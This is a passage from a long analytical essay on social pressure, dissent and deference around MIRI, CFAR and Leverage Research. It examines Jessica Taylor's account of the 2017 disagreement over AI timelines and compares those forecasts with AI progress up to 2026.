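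Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people could have very good and very bad experiences of the same organisation. She thought a major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. She called this having a good BATNA, a negotiation term for the best alternative if no agreement is reached. A programmer with savings and a standing offer from Google, for example, has a better BATNA than someone whose right to stay in the country depends on their job.

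Losing a job at CFAR, MIRI or a similar place could threaten more than a person's income and housing. Salamon recalls that some people feared their lives would not matter if they lost one. Belief in AI risk itself creates this fear, because if humanity is in danger and only a few organisations can help, a job at one of them is worth far more than its salary. Brennan describes people who hold this belief but lack the skills or the health to do much about it, and who attach themselves to any project that might help. At best they collect rejections or move between small grants and badly run nonprofits, and at worst they end up in a dysfunctional group. Brennan advises the community not to treat people's lives as pointless if they can't work in AI safety.

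Such a fear would discourage people from challenging their employer's plans. It is less clear how it would affect doubts about the danger, because someone who stopped believing in the danger would also have no reason to think that only this job mattered. But they would first have to go through a period of doubt while their work still seemed to be the point of their life.

Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, recalls that she and many others spent most of their social lives inside the community and grew distant from family and old friends who didn't understand why the work was so important. A researcher who worked at MIRI at almost exactly the same time, overlapping with her from March 2015 to June 2017, replied that this had not happened to them. They kept up with friends from social dancing and stayed close to their family, which they described as really good. They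 wrote that making friends only through work would have been easiest, as it is for a paid political activist, but that they had felt no stronger pull than that.

MIRI therefore did not routinely cut its employees off. The researcher had friends before taking the job and could easily stay close to family, and people without these ties would have felt the same pull more strongly. Both accounts are also consistent with MIRI never having asked anyone to give up outside friends. Taylor blames the distance partly on the work being hard to explain, a problem common to many unusual jobs.

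### Debugging between unequals

Debugging can be harmless, as when one friend helps another work out why they keep putting off their taxes. It becomes more delicate when the helper also decides whether the other person keeps their job, because that person has to describe their weaknesses to someone who will later judge their work. If they reject the diagnosis, the helper may call them defensive. A therapist could also call a client defensive, but, as Taylor points out, therapists have a professional norm of treating only strangers.

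Taylor writes that Salamon, who then led CFAR, did much of the debugging around CFAR and MIRI. She quotes Ben Hoffman, a critic of both organisations, as saying that every conversation with Salamon turned into Salamon debugging the other person, and says she and others recognised the description. Taylor also reports second-hand that CFAR staff mixed debugging with discussions about conflicts that could end with someone leaving. This would make it hard for the person being debugged to tell whether a colleague was trying to help them or to win the dispute.

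A CFAR colleague of Salamon's gave a milder account, writing that staff rarely debugged one another explicitly, and that when they did, it was clearly voluntary and fairly even. In their own conversations, Salamon had done something like debugging to the colleague about three times for every two times the colleague had done it to her. The colleague counted about three employees in CFAR's history whose jobs had involved the kind of debugging that Salamon later became uncomfortable with.

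Salamon thought this understated how many people had been affected and how bad it had sometimes been, especially in the early years. But she agreed that most people at CFAR, particularly later on, had suffered little or nothing from it. Her reply is somewhat more credible because it goes against her own interest. The three-to-two ratio is reassuring about how often each of them took the lead, but debugging the head of an organisation doesn't give an employee the power to fire her.

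Debugging could affect belief in AI risk if people treated a doubt as a fault to repair. Suppose an employee says the organisation's plan no longer makes sense to them, and a senior colleague asks what fear lies behind this. The conversation has then moved from whether the plan makes sense to what is wrong with the employee, even if the question is kind and the fear is real. Taylor says it was common to have theories about how other people were broken and how to fix them, and that she had them too. She doesn't describe a debugging session aimed at someone's doubts about AI.

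### Leverage Research

Housing, work and therapy overlapped most at Leverage Research, a nonprofit on the edge of the community that the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Its early funders included Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, and one of its first employees, Nevin Freeman, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI. According to Laurenson's 2026 history, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, the group moved from New York to Oakland, outgrew a large house and took over a four-storey apartment building on Lake Merritt. Anders dissolved most of it in 2019 but still runs a smaller organisation of the same name, whose employees don't live together.

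Living together began as a sensible way to save money, and by many accounts it was fun. Members sang sea shanties, put on plays and went to Denny's at two in the morning. Leverage also provided meals and transport and handled people's post. Members typically dated one another. They also acted as one another's therapists, and Leverage looked after anyone whose sessions led to a crisis. Brennan thinks this looked compassionate but left many researchers relying on one source for almost everything, including their friends and their sense of purpose. Some employees from abroad also needed their jobs to keep their visas.

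Leverage's central doctrine was Connection Theory, Anders's account of how the mind works. According to the theory, people have a few basic goals and do whatever they believe will achieve them, so changing the right belief should change their behaviour. Members looked for that belief by charting, which meant drawing boxes for a person's actions and beliefs and joining them with arrows. Freeman, for example, felt uncomfortable walking past people in the street. With a colleague's help, he traced the feeling to his beliefs about how society decides that someone is creepy, and the two of them discussed those beliefs until he felt the beliefs had changed. He remembers waves of tingling and relaxation, and was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards.

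In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an essay about the harm she felt Leverage had done her. In a passage Taylor quotes, she wrote that trainers did "vulnerable, deep psychological work" with people they also lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. People mostly debugged those below them, sometimes their equals, and never those above them. She said Leverage had been very good at convincing her she was wrong, and that it took her years after leaving to trust herself again.

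Several of Curzi's former colleagues were grateful to her for speaking up but disputed parts of her account. One person from her working group told Laurenson that many of the specifics were "diametrically opposed" to what they felt had happened. Curzi declined to comment for Laurenson's article. Laurenson discloses that one of her main sources is a close friend. Oliver Habryka, who had interned at Leverage, thought almost everything in the article was literally true but that it emphasised the wrong things.

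### Conflicting accounts of the same building

An anonymous 2021 post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, describes how friends of the organisation's members understood it. Its author had never worked there but had shown a draft to at least three people who had. A former employee, also anonymous, replied point by point.

| | *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* | The former employee's reply |
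|---|---|---|
| Housing | Perhaps half the members lived in the building, and newcomers felt particular encouragement to do so | Lived there at first for convenience and then moved out, and nobody seemed to mind |
| Debugging | Leverage expected it of paid members, with a trainer who was part manager, part therapist | It was optional, and members could choose or change their trainer, who did not assess their work |
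| Secrecy | Members signed an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything | The rules were looser than at ordinary companies and allowed personal blogs |
| Purpose | To take over American or world government in order to improve it | To improve the world through social science |
| Other groups | Only Leverage had a plan that could work | Went on respecting MIRI and giving money to other causes |

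The former employee and the anonymous author could both be describing what they knew. The former employee acknowledged that two smaller groups within Leverage may have expected their members to train one another, and knew of at least two colleagues who had seriously bad experiences. Leverage's official position was also that debugging was optional, but the anonymous author believed individual trainers had made it clear they expected it. Making sessions voluntary does little to protect someone who thinks refusing will disappoint the person they live with.

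The accounts also cover different periods. Another former employee, a friend of Anders, found it strange to call Leverage demanding, because in his day people complained of too much freedom. When someone suggested this had changed around 2017, he agreed it might have, and said he was not a reliable witness for the later years. Curzi's worst experiences date from that later period.

The two people who wrote favourable accounts also both had lives outside Leverage. The first saw an outside counsellor and had two partners who did not work there. The second was building a company and had mostly outside friends, and he suggested that this might make his experience unusual. This pattern would fit Van Nostrand's view that people who can leave are safer. But being happy at Leverage could instead have made it easier for people to keep up with friends elsewhere.

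Romantic relationships also linked work and private life. Laurenson reports that Anders had relationships with colleagues, and that in 2018 he kept one of them secret from a partner who was also his employee. He told her it was "the worst thing I've done". Many members believed that his relationships influenced who received resources. The anonymous poster had no reason to think that any of the relationships were non-consensual, and almost regretted raising the subject because it gave readers a misleading picture. Salamon agreed with a colleague who wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had ever slept with a subordinate. CFAR staff sometimes invited their partners to attend or help at workshops, which the colleague thought carried some risk.

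Funders could affect what Leverage's members studied. One funder, who was interested in energy healing, introduced several members to a healer at one of his houses. Some then took her two-year course, which cost about $10,000 per person, with help from Leverage or a funder. The man who had introduced them to the healer later sent them a practitioner of bodywork, an alternative therapy based on touch, and bodywork became a major part of Leverage's psychology programme.

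### Two people who objected

Emily Crotteau was one of Leverage's most skilled bodywork practitioners. By the summer of 2018 she had noticed people suffering headaches, nausea and fear after sessions, and on 4 July she called a safety meeting. Colleagues added panic attacks, rashes and temporary paralysis to her list, and she recommended slowing the research down. She told Laurenson that Anders soon rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders said he had believed that Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. She thought of leaving but stayed because she expected things to get worse and would not abandon her colleagues. Her reason for staying did not depend on agreeing with the leadership, as with the commune members who stayed where many people loved them.

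Tee Barnett belonged to a group whose members came to believe in "intention objects", harmful things in the mind that could pass from one person to another. They told him that he was spreading these objects without knowing it and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. Barnett was curious about the idea and had found the group's meditations helpful, but he refused and left. "I draw the line at being controlled on that basis," he told Laurenson.

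Of the reports about Leverage, Barnett's story comes closest to showing a tie that depended on a belief. He did not have to profess anything, but to stay he had to limit whom he saw because of what his colleagues believed. He compared this to a situation in which only some people believe in germs, and those who do avoid a sick person who sees no reason for it. The members who avoided others may have been sincerely afraid and not have wanted to punish anyone for disagreeing.

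According to Brennan, Leverage disliked firing anyone and moved researchers who were a poor fit from one group to another. As a result, some people stayed even though they were being harmed or were harming others. Although Leverage rarely threatened to expel members, they could feel unable to leave because they depended on it for so much.

### How isolation grew

Leverage's isolation came partly from its own secrecy. Its research groups hid their work even from one another, so the healthier groups could not act as a check on the others. Hostility from the wider community also contributed. Brennan reports that members of organisations with a bad reputation, including Leverage, had to justify or apologise for their work at parties, so they went to fewer of them. The former employee who answered the anonymous post called this hostility the worst part of their time at Leverage, and said it had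 included hate mail. Critics who meant to warn people about Leverage may have made it more isolated. Brennan advises staying friends with people in such groups and talking with them normally, without making them defend the group.

Isolation can also make a weak argument look popular. Brennan describes the leader of another small group who dealt with objections by asking other followers to talk to the person who had raised them. If three followers told him he was wrong and a fourth took his side, he would send the fourth. The objector would hear from an apparently independent person that the leader was right, and never learn about the other three. If each of four followers independently had a 25% chance of agreeing with the leader, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

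Most isolation happens without any such trick. People judge whether an idea is reasonable by how those around them react, so someone who sees only believers will conclude that everyone agrees. Brennan therefore advises people to keep several groups of friends, and to keep work, housing and therapy separate. Before accepting something because everyone seems to believe it, they should check the argument themselves or ask someone they didn't meet through the group. This advice would be useful to a newcomer to Berkeley who is deciding what to believe about AI, whether or not anyone is pressuring them.

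### Where the pressure came from

AI was not the main subject at Leverage. New recruits heard that they could work on making AI go well, but also on ageing, factory farming or the decline of modern society. According to Laurenson, most members ruled out AI research early on because they concluded that nobody could do it safely. They therefore seem to have taken the danger seriously, but it was not what held the group together. None of these accounts describes anyone getting into trouble over their views on AI.

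Leverage shows that a group of this kind can put intense pressure on its members without making belief in AI risk its central doctrine. This weakens the case for blaming that belief for whatever pressure existed at MIRI or CFAR, because other things they had in common with Leverage could have produced it, such as debugging between people of unequal standing, overlapping ties and a sense that a few special people might save the world. The example also makes it more plausible that close ties strengthened belief in AI risk in Berkeley. If such ties could make a theory of psychology more convincing in Oakland, they could presumably do the same for a theory about AI in Berkeley, though the example of Leverage can't establish whether they did.

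Most of Brennan's interviewees would object to an explanation based only on social ties. They stressed that the beliefs had been the core of the trouble and that isolation had made it worse. At Leverage, the doctrine shaped the kind of pressure members felt. People who think that minds can infect one another will avoid their friends, and people who think that charting reveals their true beliefs may act on what it seems to reveal. Brennan describes members setting a firm intention to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who said in this way that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation.

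Brennan also found that groups stayed healthier when their work had results that people could check. The members of Leverage who were building a cryptocurrency did better than those who spent ten hours at a time debugging one another. CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. Work on AI risk is harder to classify this way. It concerns machines instead of the members' own feelings, and MIRI's mathematicians could check one another's proofs, but nobody in 2017 could check a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in fifteen years.

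People who knew both places generally thought that Leverage had been much worse. A former CFAR employee estimated that senior people at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging their juniors as those at CFAR. Salamon guessed that debugging in CFAR's early years had done about a tenth as much damage per person as in the worst parts of Leverage in 2018 and 2019. But the former employee thought the overall pressure around MIRI and Leverage might have been similar, because MIRI's leaders believed there might be little time left before human-level AI, which made their story about the future more urgent than Leverage's. Some of the pressure at MIRI may therefore have come from the forecast itself, which Taylor came to dispute.

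## Disagreeing about AI timelines at MIRI

Jessica Taylor agreed with her colleagues at MIRI that advanced AI could be disastrous, but came to disagree with them about when it would arrive. She was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, and in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* she counts some of that work among her best research. People were already calling MIRI a cult when she joined, but this didn't trouble her much because she thought unusual ideas could still be reasonable. The dispute over timelines began in her last year, and she published her account of it in October 2021, four years after she had a breakdown.

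Two replies carry particular weight because they come from people who worked at MIRI at the time. One is by the researcher whose time there overlapped almost exactly with Taylor's and who asked readers not to use their name. The other is by Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for much of that period.

### A sudden change in the forecasts

In early 2017 Taylor attended a conference on AI at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The Go program AlphaGo had recently beaten some of the world's best players, and another attendee remarked on a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher, whom Taylor doesn't name, was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. By her account, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. One person had noticed that his estimate only ever got shorter, and decided to shorten it all at once instead of gradually.

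Adopting now the estimate one expects to hold later can be sensible. Someone who can predict that next year's evidence will lower their estimate from 30 years to 20 already has reason to say 20. But this only works if the earlier changes to their estimate came from evidence about AI. If those changes came from hearing friends' estimates shrink, adopting the shorter estimate early gives those friends another short estimate to react to.

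The colleague confirmed that Yudkowsky and Soares had moved sharply towards shorter timelines and that other MIRI researchers had come to agree with them. Such a quick change is equally consistent with an informational cascade, in which researchers copied their leaders, and with persuasion by public evidence, since everybody saw AlphaGo at about the same time.

### The effort to change her mind

Taylor writes that there was "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that human-level AI was probably coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI. She says people objected even to abstract talk that had nothing to do with new algorithms. She kept disagreeing, but for many months she worried that she might ruin everything by not giving the official view the benefit of the doubt.

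The colleague agreed that people had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others, but saw nothing sinister in it, since the leaders sincerely believed what they said. If the leaders were right, MIRI was more likely to succeed with a team that at least took short timelines seriously. The colleague's own view had hardly changed. They would not have been very surprised if human-level AI arrived in the near future, or if it didn't, and they thought this was reason enough to worry.

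A researcher could therefore work at MIRI without sharing the leaders' confidence. But the colleague's position was easier to hold there than Taylor's, because the colleague already accepted what the leaders needed for their planning, while Taylor thought the leaders were probably wrong.

People can plan for something without thinking it likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives in 10 years, after 100 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 40, after 1,000. An extra year of work is worth less the more others have already done, so suppose it is worth 1/100 in the early case and 1/1,000 in the late one. A year aimed at the early case is then worth 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.002, and a year aimed at the late case is worth 0.8 × 1/1,000 = 0.0008, so the early case deserves priority even though it is only a quarter as likely. In a 2019 discussion of timelines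 on LessWrong, someone cited a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt that makes this argument in general form.

On this reasoning, MIRI could have asked Taylor to work as if time were short without asking her to change her forecast. But people who plan this way for years may forget that short timelines were a planning assumption and start to quote them as a forecast. Another participant in the 2019 discussion advised settling the probabilities before asking how much each outcome matters.

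### Secret projects and an unwritten blog post

According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive about its research, and she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. She says researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, since anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

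The colleague said the charge of secrecy was partly true. Yudkowsky and Soares had told the team that some things might have to stay secret, and had begun to apply this to work that might bring human-level AI closer. The colleague remembered the reason as having less to do with timelines than with the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which someone would immediately use any advance. The colleague did not recall anyone forbidding them to know, at least in broad outline, what another researcher was doing, but said they might be misremembering. They had sometimes been deliberately vague about whether they knew any secrets, and hoped this had not added to Taylor's impression.

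Taylor and the colleague could both be right, since Taylor remembers a rule against asking, while the colleague remembers only that there was no rule against knowing. Still, a researcher who stayed until June 2017 would probably remember an instruction not to ask. Perhaps an executive gave it to only some people.

Taylor also says that someone discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about timelines among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invites readers to judge how dangerous it is. The colleague did not respond to this claim.

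The argument for keeping timelines private has some merit. In 2019 one LessWrong user compared timelines to the question of whether nuclear weapons were possible, which physicists had good reason not to discuss in public. Another pointed out that even a conclusion stated without its reasoning can reveal information. The United States officially justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures did not support this, so the Soviet Union inferred that the shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy.

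A third participant suggested a compromise: forecasters would publish their probabilities and say what share of their reasoning they were keeping private, so that readers would know how much they were taking on trust. A forecaster could report, for example, that 40% of their reasoning rested on technical ideas they would not discuss and 60% on the record of earlier technologies.

People who think it is dangerous to explain why AI is close can't answer critics in public, so the debate sounds more sceptical to outsiders than it is. But if Taylor is right, the same worry also kept a doubter from publishing, which would have protected the leaders' forecast from criticism, whether or not anyone intended that.

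### What Soares replied

Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was honestly describing her experiences as she remembered them, and that the colleague's account more or less matched his own memory. He therefore accepted in general terms that MIRI's leaders had changed their timelines and had repeatedly tried to persuade her. But he recognised some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him. He did not go through them one by one, and he was wary of discouraging others from criticising a former employer.

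In his main example, Taylor had quoted him as saying that "we must" use AI to design nanotechnology that could produce a human emulation, a working copy of a person's mind in a computer. He said he would have called this his best concrete idea so far, one he had no great confidence in, and that "we" had meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered such misunderstandings happening regularly before she left. Taylor thanked him, added a link to his comment and replied that she had never meant to say the plan was fixed or that MIRI in particular had to carry it out.

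Talk about timelines could easily have gone wrong in the same way. If a director says "we have ten years" as a basis for planning, an employee who doubts it may hear a fact that everyone must accept.

A reader of this exchange wondered whether MIRI was an advocacy group or a research institute. He imagined an anti-tax campaign that becomes a think tank and hires honest economists. One of them finds signs that taxes sometimes help the economy, but hesitates to tell a boss famous for denouncing them. Someone else replied that MIRI was purely a research organisation and had said almost nothing in public for four years, but conceded that this did not address the point about incentives.

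### "Better at meta-rationality than Eliezer Yudkowsky"

Someone in the community, whom Taylor does not name, told her that to doubt short timelines she must think she was better at meta-rationality than Yudkowsky, which would be an enormous claim. Meta-rationality here means roughly the skill of judging how far to trust one's own and other people's reasoning. The argument is that Yudkowsky reasons better than she does and expects human-level AI soon, so if she disagrees, the mistake is probably hers.

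Suppose Yudkowsky answers 70% of yes-or-no questions like this correctly and Taylor answers 65% correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, he will be right 56% of the time and she will be right 44% of the time. She should therefore take his view seriously, but she can think she might be right this time without having an especially high opinion of her own judgment.

The group also becomes less accurate if Taylor gives in to Yudkowsky. If she and an equally good colleague each make up their own minds, and the three go with the majority, they will be right about 74% of the time. If both copy Yudkowsky, the group will be right 70% of the time, as often as he would be alone.

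The person making this argument also assumed that Yudkowsky was the right person to follow. During the same decade, several of the best-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, said that human-level AI was far away. Anyone who believed Yudkowsky over them was deciding for themselves who reasons best, and this person thought Taylor had no standing to do that.

Taylor later added a note to her post saying that Yudkowsky would "aggressively disagree" with this way of forming beliefs, as would anyone who thinks in the manner of the Sequences. The remark therefore shows how one person near MIRI thought, but it is weak evidence of what MIRI's leaders taught.

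Other evidence about Yudkowsky's standing is mixed. The colleague recalled a joke at MIRI about how much the chance of success would fall if a bus hit a given researcher. People usually ranked Yudkowsky first, but thought a couple of the other researchers together mattered more than him.

Taylor also reports that Anna Salamon objected to comments by Michael Vassar, then Taylor's collaborator, on the strengths and weaknesses of various people, including some leaders at MIRI and CFAR. Salamon said Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and that the community would find it harder to act without agreement on who its leaders were. At the time, Taylor thought she was mainly concerned with keeping everyone behind the same leaders. According to Taylor, Salamon later explained that she had worried about bias, because the comments were selectively lowering people's opinions.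 Fair criticism of Yudkowsky would have been welcome only if her concern was bias.

### How deference goes wrong

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, accepts that people must often rely on others who know more. But he worries that people who borrow a belief don't get the reasoning behind it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years only because Yudkowsky does can't tell whether a new Go program should shorten that to eight. They also have less reason to look for evidence, since they plan to keep deferring whatever they find.

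Followers may also adopt a belief that the leader doesn't hold, because they guess at what explains his actions and then believe the guess. If he focuses on short timelines because work helps most if disaster comes early, they may conclude that he is sure timelines are short. And because people tend to defer to whoever already has a following, the mistakes of a few can spread to a whole field, which then leaves other possibilities unexplored. Benson-Tilsen advises people to notice when they are deferring and to give weight to what they can see for themselves. One reader answered that relying on others saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they rely on mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians.

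Benson-Tilsen included himself in the criticism three years later, in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). He writes that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would give a long strategic explanation. He wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks this kind of deference led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build human-level AI, even though he considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject.

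Wei Dai, who has written on LessWrong for many years, disagreed that Yudkowsky was the right person to defer to. He listed strategic mistakes by Yudkowsky that he had thought obvious at the time and had argued against in public, such as believing that a small, careful team could win the race to build AI. He held Yudkowsky largely responsible for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and did not explicitly discourage it. He thought people who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have mastered these strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question would take a career to master, and that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Wei Dai also asked whether being paid by an organisation that Yudkowsky founded had contributed to the deference. Benson-Tilsen said he had felt that being paid obliged him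 to defer less.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives another example, the reaction to Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which treated an early death for everyone as virtually certain. The post contained few substantial arguments, although a later post did contain them. *On Deference* attributes the post's impact to Yudkowsky's name and doubts that a similar post by anyone else would have had nearly as much effect. This is plausible, but nobody can test it by repeating the event with a different author.

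### Second-hand timelines in 2025

By 2025 most people and funders working on existential risk assumed that human-level AI was less than ten years away. Benson-Tilsen called this consensus "somewhat overconfident" and also "somewhat unreal", because he suspected that many who stated it had no reason except that others believed it. He wanted them to name the person they were deferring to, so that a critic could answer that person's argument, but he did not ask them to stop deferring. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* he added that deference can make a question look settled when it isn't.

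In a related discussion, someone objected that people base most beliefs they can't easily check on a general impression, and that this often works well. Another person replied that timelines are unusual because they are so uncertain and so many decisions depend on them. This person had spoken to more than five funders about research into raising human intelligence, and all of them had dismissed it on the grounds that timelines were short.

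*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is harsher. It describes the people most devoted to near-term predictions as insular, intolerant of disagreement and more like a "niche subculture" than a scientific community. Benson-Tilsen's complaint is more informative, because he belongs to the group and admits to the habit himself. But his admission is about his choice of research topic, and he only infers that other people do the same with timelines.

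### Which explanation fits?

Taylor's colleagues seem to have tried ordinary persuasion first. They believed their reasons and kept talking to her when she disagreed, but they did not persuade her. It is harder to say why the other researchers came to agree, because neither Taylor nor the colleague describes how each of them did. They might have examined the arguments, or trusted Yudkowsky and Soares.

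Selection may have contributed to the agreement. Taylor and the colleague both left in 2017, so MIRI lost a doubter and an agnostic. If they had been the only two unconvinced people in a team of ten, their leaving would have raised agreement from 80% to 100% without anyone changing their mind. Neither gives timelines as the reason for leaving. Taylor suspects that hiring had a similar effect, and writes that someone who readily trusted their own judgement over an organisation's story would probably not have got the job.

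Taylor did not conform in what she believed or in what she told her colleagues, but she held back from publishing and wrote openly about the subject only after she had left. That fits the pattern of people who voice old doubts once their ties matter less, but an employee who respects a confidentiality policy would do the same. She describes something like moral pressure, the suggestion that disagreeing aloud might help destroy the world, which would work best on the most conscientious people. She does not report that anyone threatened her job over timelines.

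### *The AI Timelines Scam*

In a 2019 essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*, Taylor argued that various pressures push people to say human-level AI is near, whatever the evidence, and that many who believed it, including rationalists, had been duped. She mentioned a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity within ten years. She also examined how AI researchers on Twitter had reacted to Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. Some dismissed his criticisms as common knowledge. Taylor replied that if everybody knew deep learning couldn't reason, that was a reason not to expect human-level AI soon.

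One of the researchers Taylor quoted wrote that she had taken him slightly out of context. He agreed with many of her points and was more sceptical about near-term AI than Marcus. She apologised and added a note.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam". He argued that someone who honestly reports a biased conclusion is not lying, and that Taylor kept conflating bias with lying. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar for writing the essay and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everyone else. Taylor answered that she didn't know how aware the financier Bernie Madoff was that he was lying to his clients, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Her answer shows that people can take part in something misleading without fully admitting it to themselves. But Madoff sent his clients statements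 of trades that never took place, while her argument about timelines doesn't depend on anyone having invented anything. Alexander developed his objection in the post *Against Lie Inflation*.

Alexander also argued that bias could run the other way. Suppose someone calls the Democratic Party a scam because many Americans support it out of family habit or after seeing its advertisements. Those reasons for support could be real, but they would show nothing unless the writer compared them with people's reasons for supporting the Republicans. He thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, in which case her examples were no evidence for her conclusion. She replied that she couldn't have done so honestly, and that a court doesn't refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could argue the opposite. But she agreed that fear for their reputations would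 push people towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines.

Others agreed with Alexander on this point. One said that most AI researchers believed in long timelines, associated short ones with hype, and feared that another disappointment would cost the field its funding, as had happened before. Years later, a reader commented on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then of Open Philanthropy. The reader had suspected that people's estimates were too short because people hoped to live to see human-level AI, but now thought the biases had pointed the other way. The reader also warned that explanations based on social pressure are "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

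Taylor and her critics may have been right about different people. In 2019, a university researcher could lose respect for saying that human-level AI was ten years away, and someone at a party in Berkeley for saying it was fifty. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Giving the same survey to MIRI's staff and their friends would have tested Taylor's claim more directly than her examples did.

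### How the forecasts have fared

Five to fifteen years from early 2017 runs from early 2022 to early 2032. Someone who thought human-level AI was equally likely to arrive at any time in that period would have given it a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a year and a half of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

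| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes tasks that take a person three hours, 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
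| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, but he judged his own forecasts too slow. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet.

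The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before. From this they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model.

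If they are right, AI that exceeds human experts will arrive about ten or eleven years after the Asilomar conference, close to the middle of the range Taylor heard about. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a slightly later estimate, also within the range, by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in October 2026 put human-level AI two to three years away. Anyone in 2017 who took "5 to 15 years" to mean about five was wrong, but the forecast as a whole has held up well, and much better than Taylor's view that the arguments for it had no merit.

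These forecasters are not entirely independent of the community. Alexander, for instance, helped write *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. But test scores and company revenues don't depend on social ties, and the general public and the superforecasters, most of whom live far from Berkeley, underestimated progress the most.

### Spread by pressure and still right

A participant in the 2019 discussion returned to it six years later and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it.

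The pressures Taylor described affected what people in and around MIRI said about AI, but not how fast engineers elsewhere could improve it. MIRI's leaders could have had good reasons for their forecast even if some of their staff accepted it for poor ones.

Pressure to agree reduces how much anyone can learn from other people's agreement. Suppose a newcomer gives short timelines a 50% chance of being right and then hears a researcher endorse them. If nine in ten researchers would endorse short timelines when they are right and only two in ten when they are wrong, the newcomer should move to 82%. If pressure means that eight in ten would endorse them even when they are wrong, the newcomer should move only to 53%. The pressure makes the researcher's endorsement very weak evidence, but it doesn't make short timelines any less likely to be true.

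Progress since 2017 also does not show whether MIRI handled the disagreement fairly, because colleagues can put unfair pressure on someone who turns out to be wrong. Fast progress does not show that AI will end in catastrophe either, though Taylor still took that danger seriously in the long term. If she had written her blog post in 2017, readers could now compare her dated forecast with the leaders', and her colleagues could have checked her reasons as each new system came out.

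## What critics and former members say dissent cost them

Taylor does not seem to have lost her job at MIRI over her disagreement about timelines. She and other critics mostly describe less visible losses, such as standing, friends, opportunities to work or trust in their own judgement, and some kept quiet for years.

Most of these people objected to how organisations treated staff, spent money or kept secrets, not to the claim that AI is dangerous, and several of them believed in the danger themselves. A community might punish complaints about its leaders and still tolerate doubts about AI, so the treatment of these critics is weak evidence of how people who doubted the risk were treated.

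### How readers received Taylor's account

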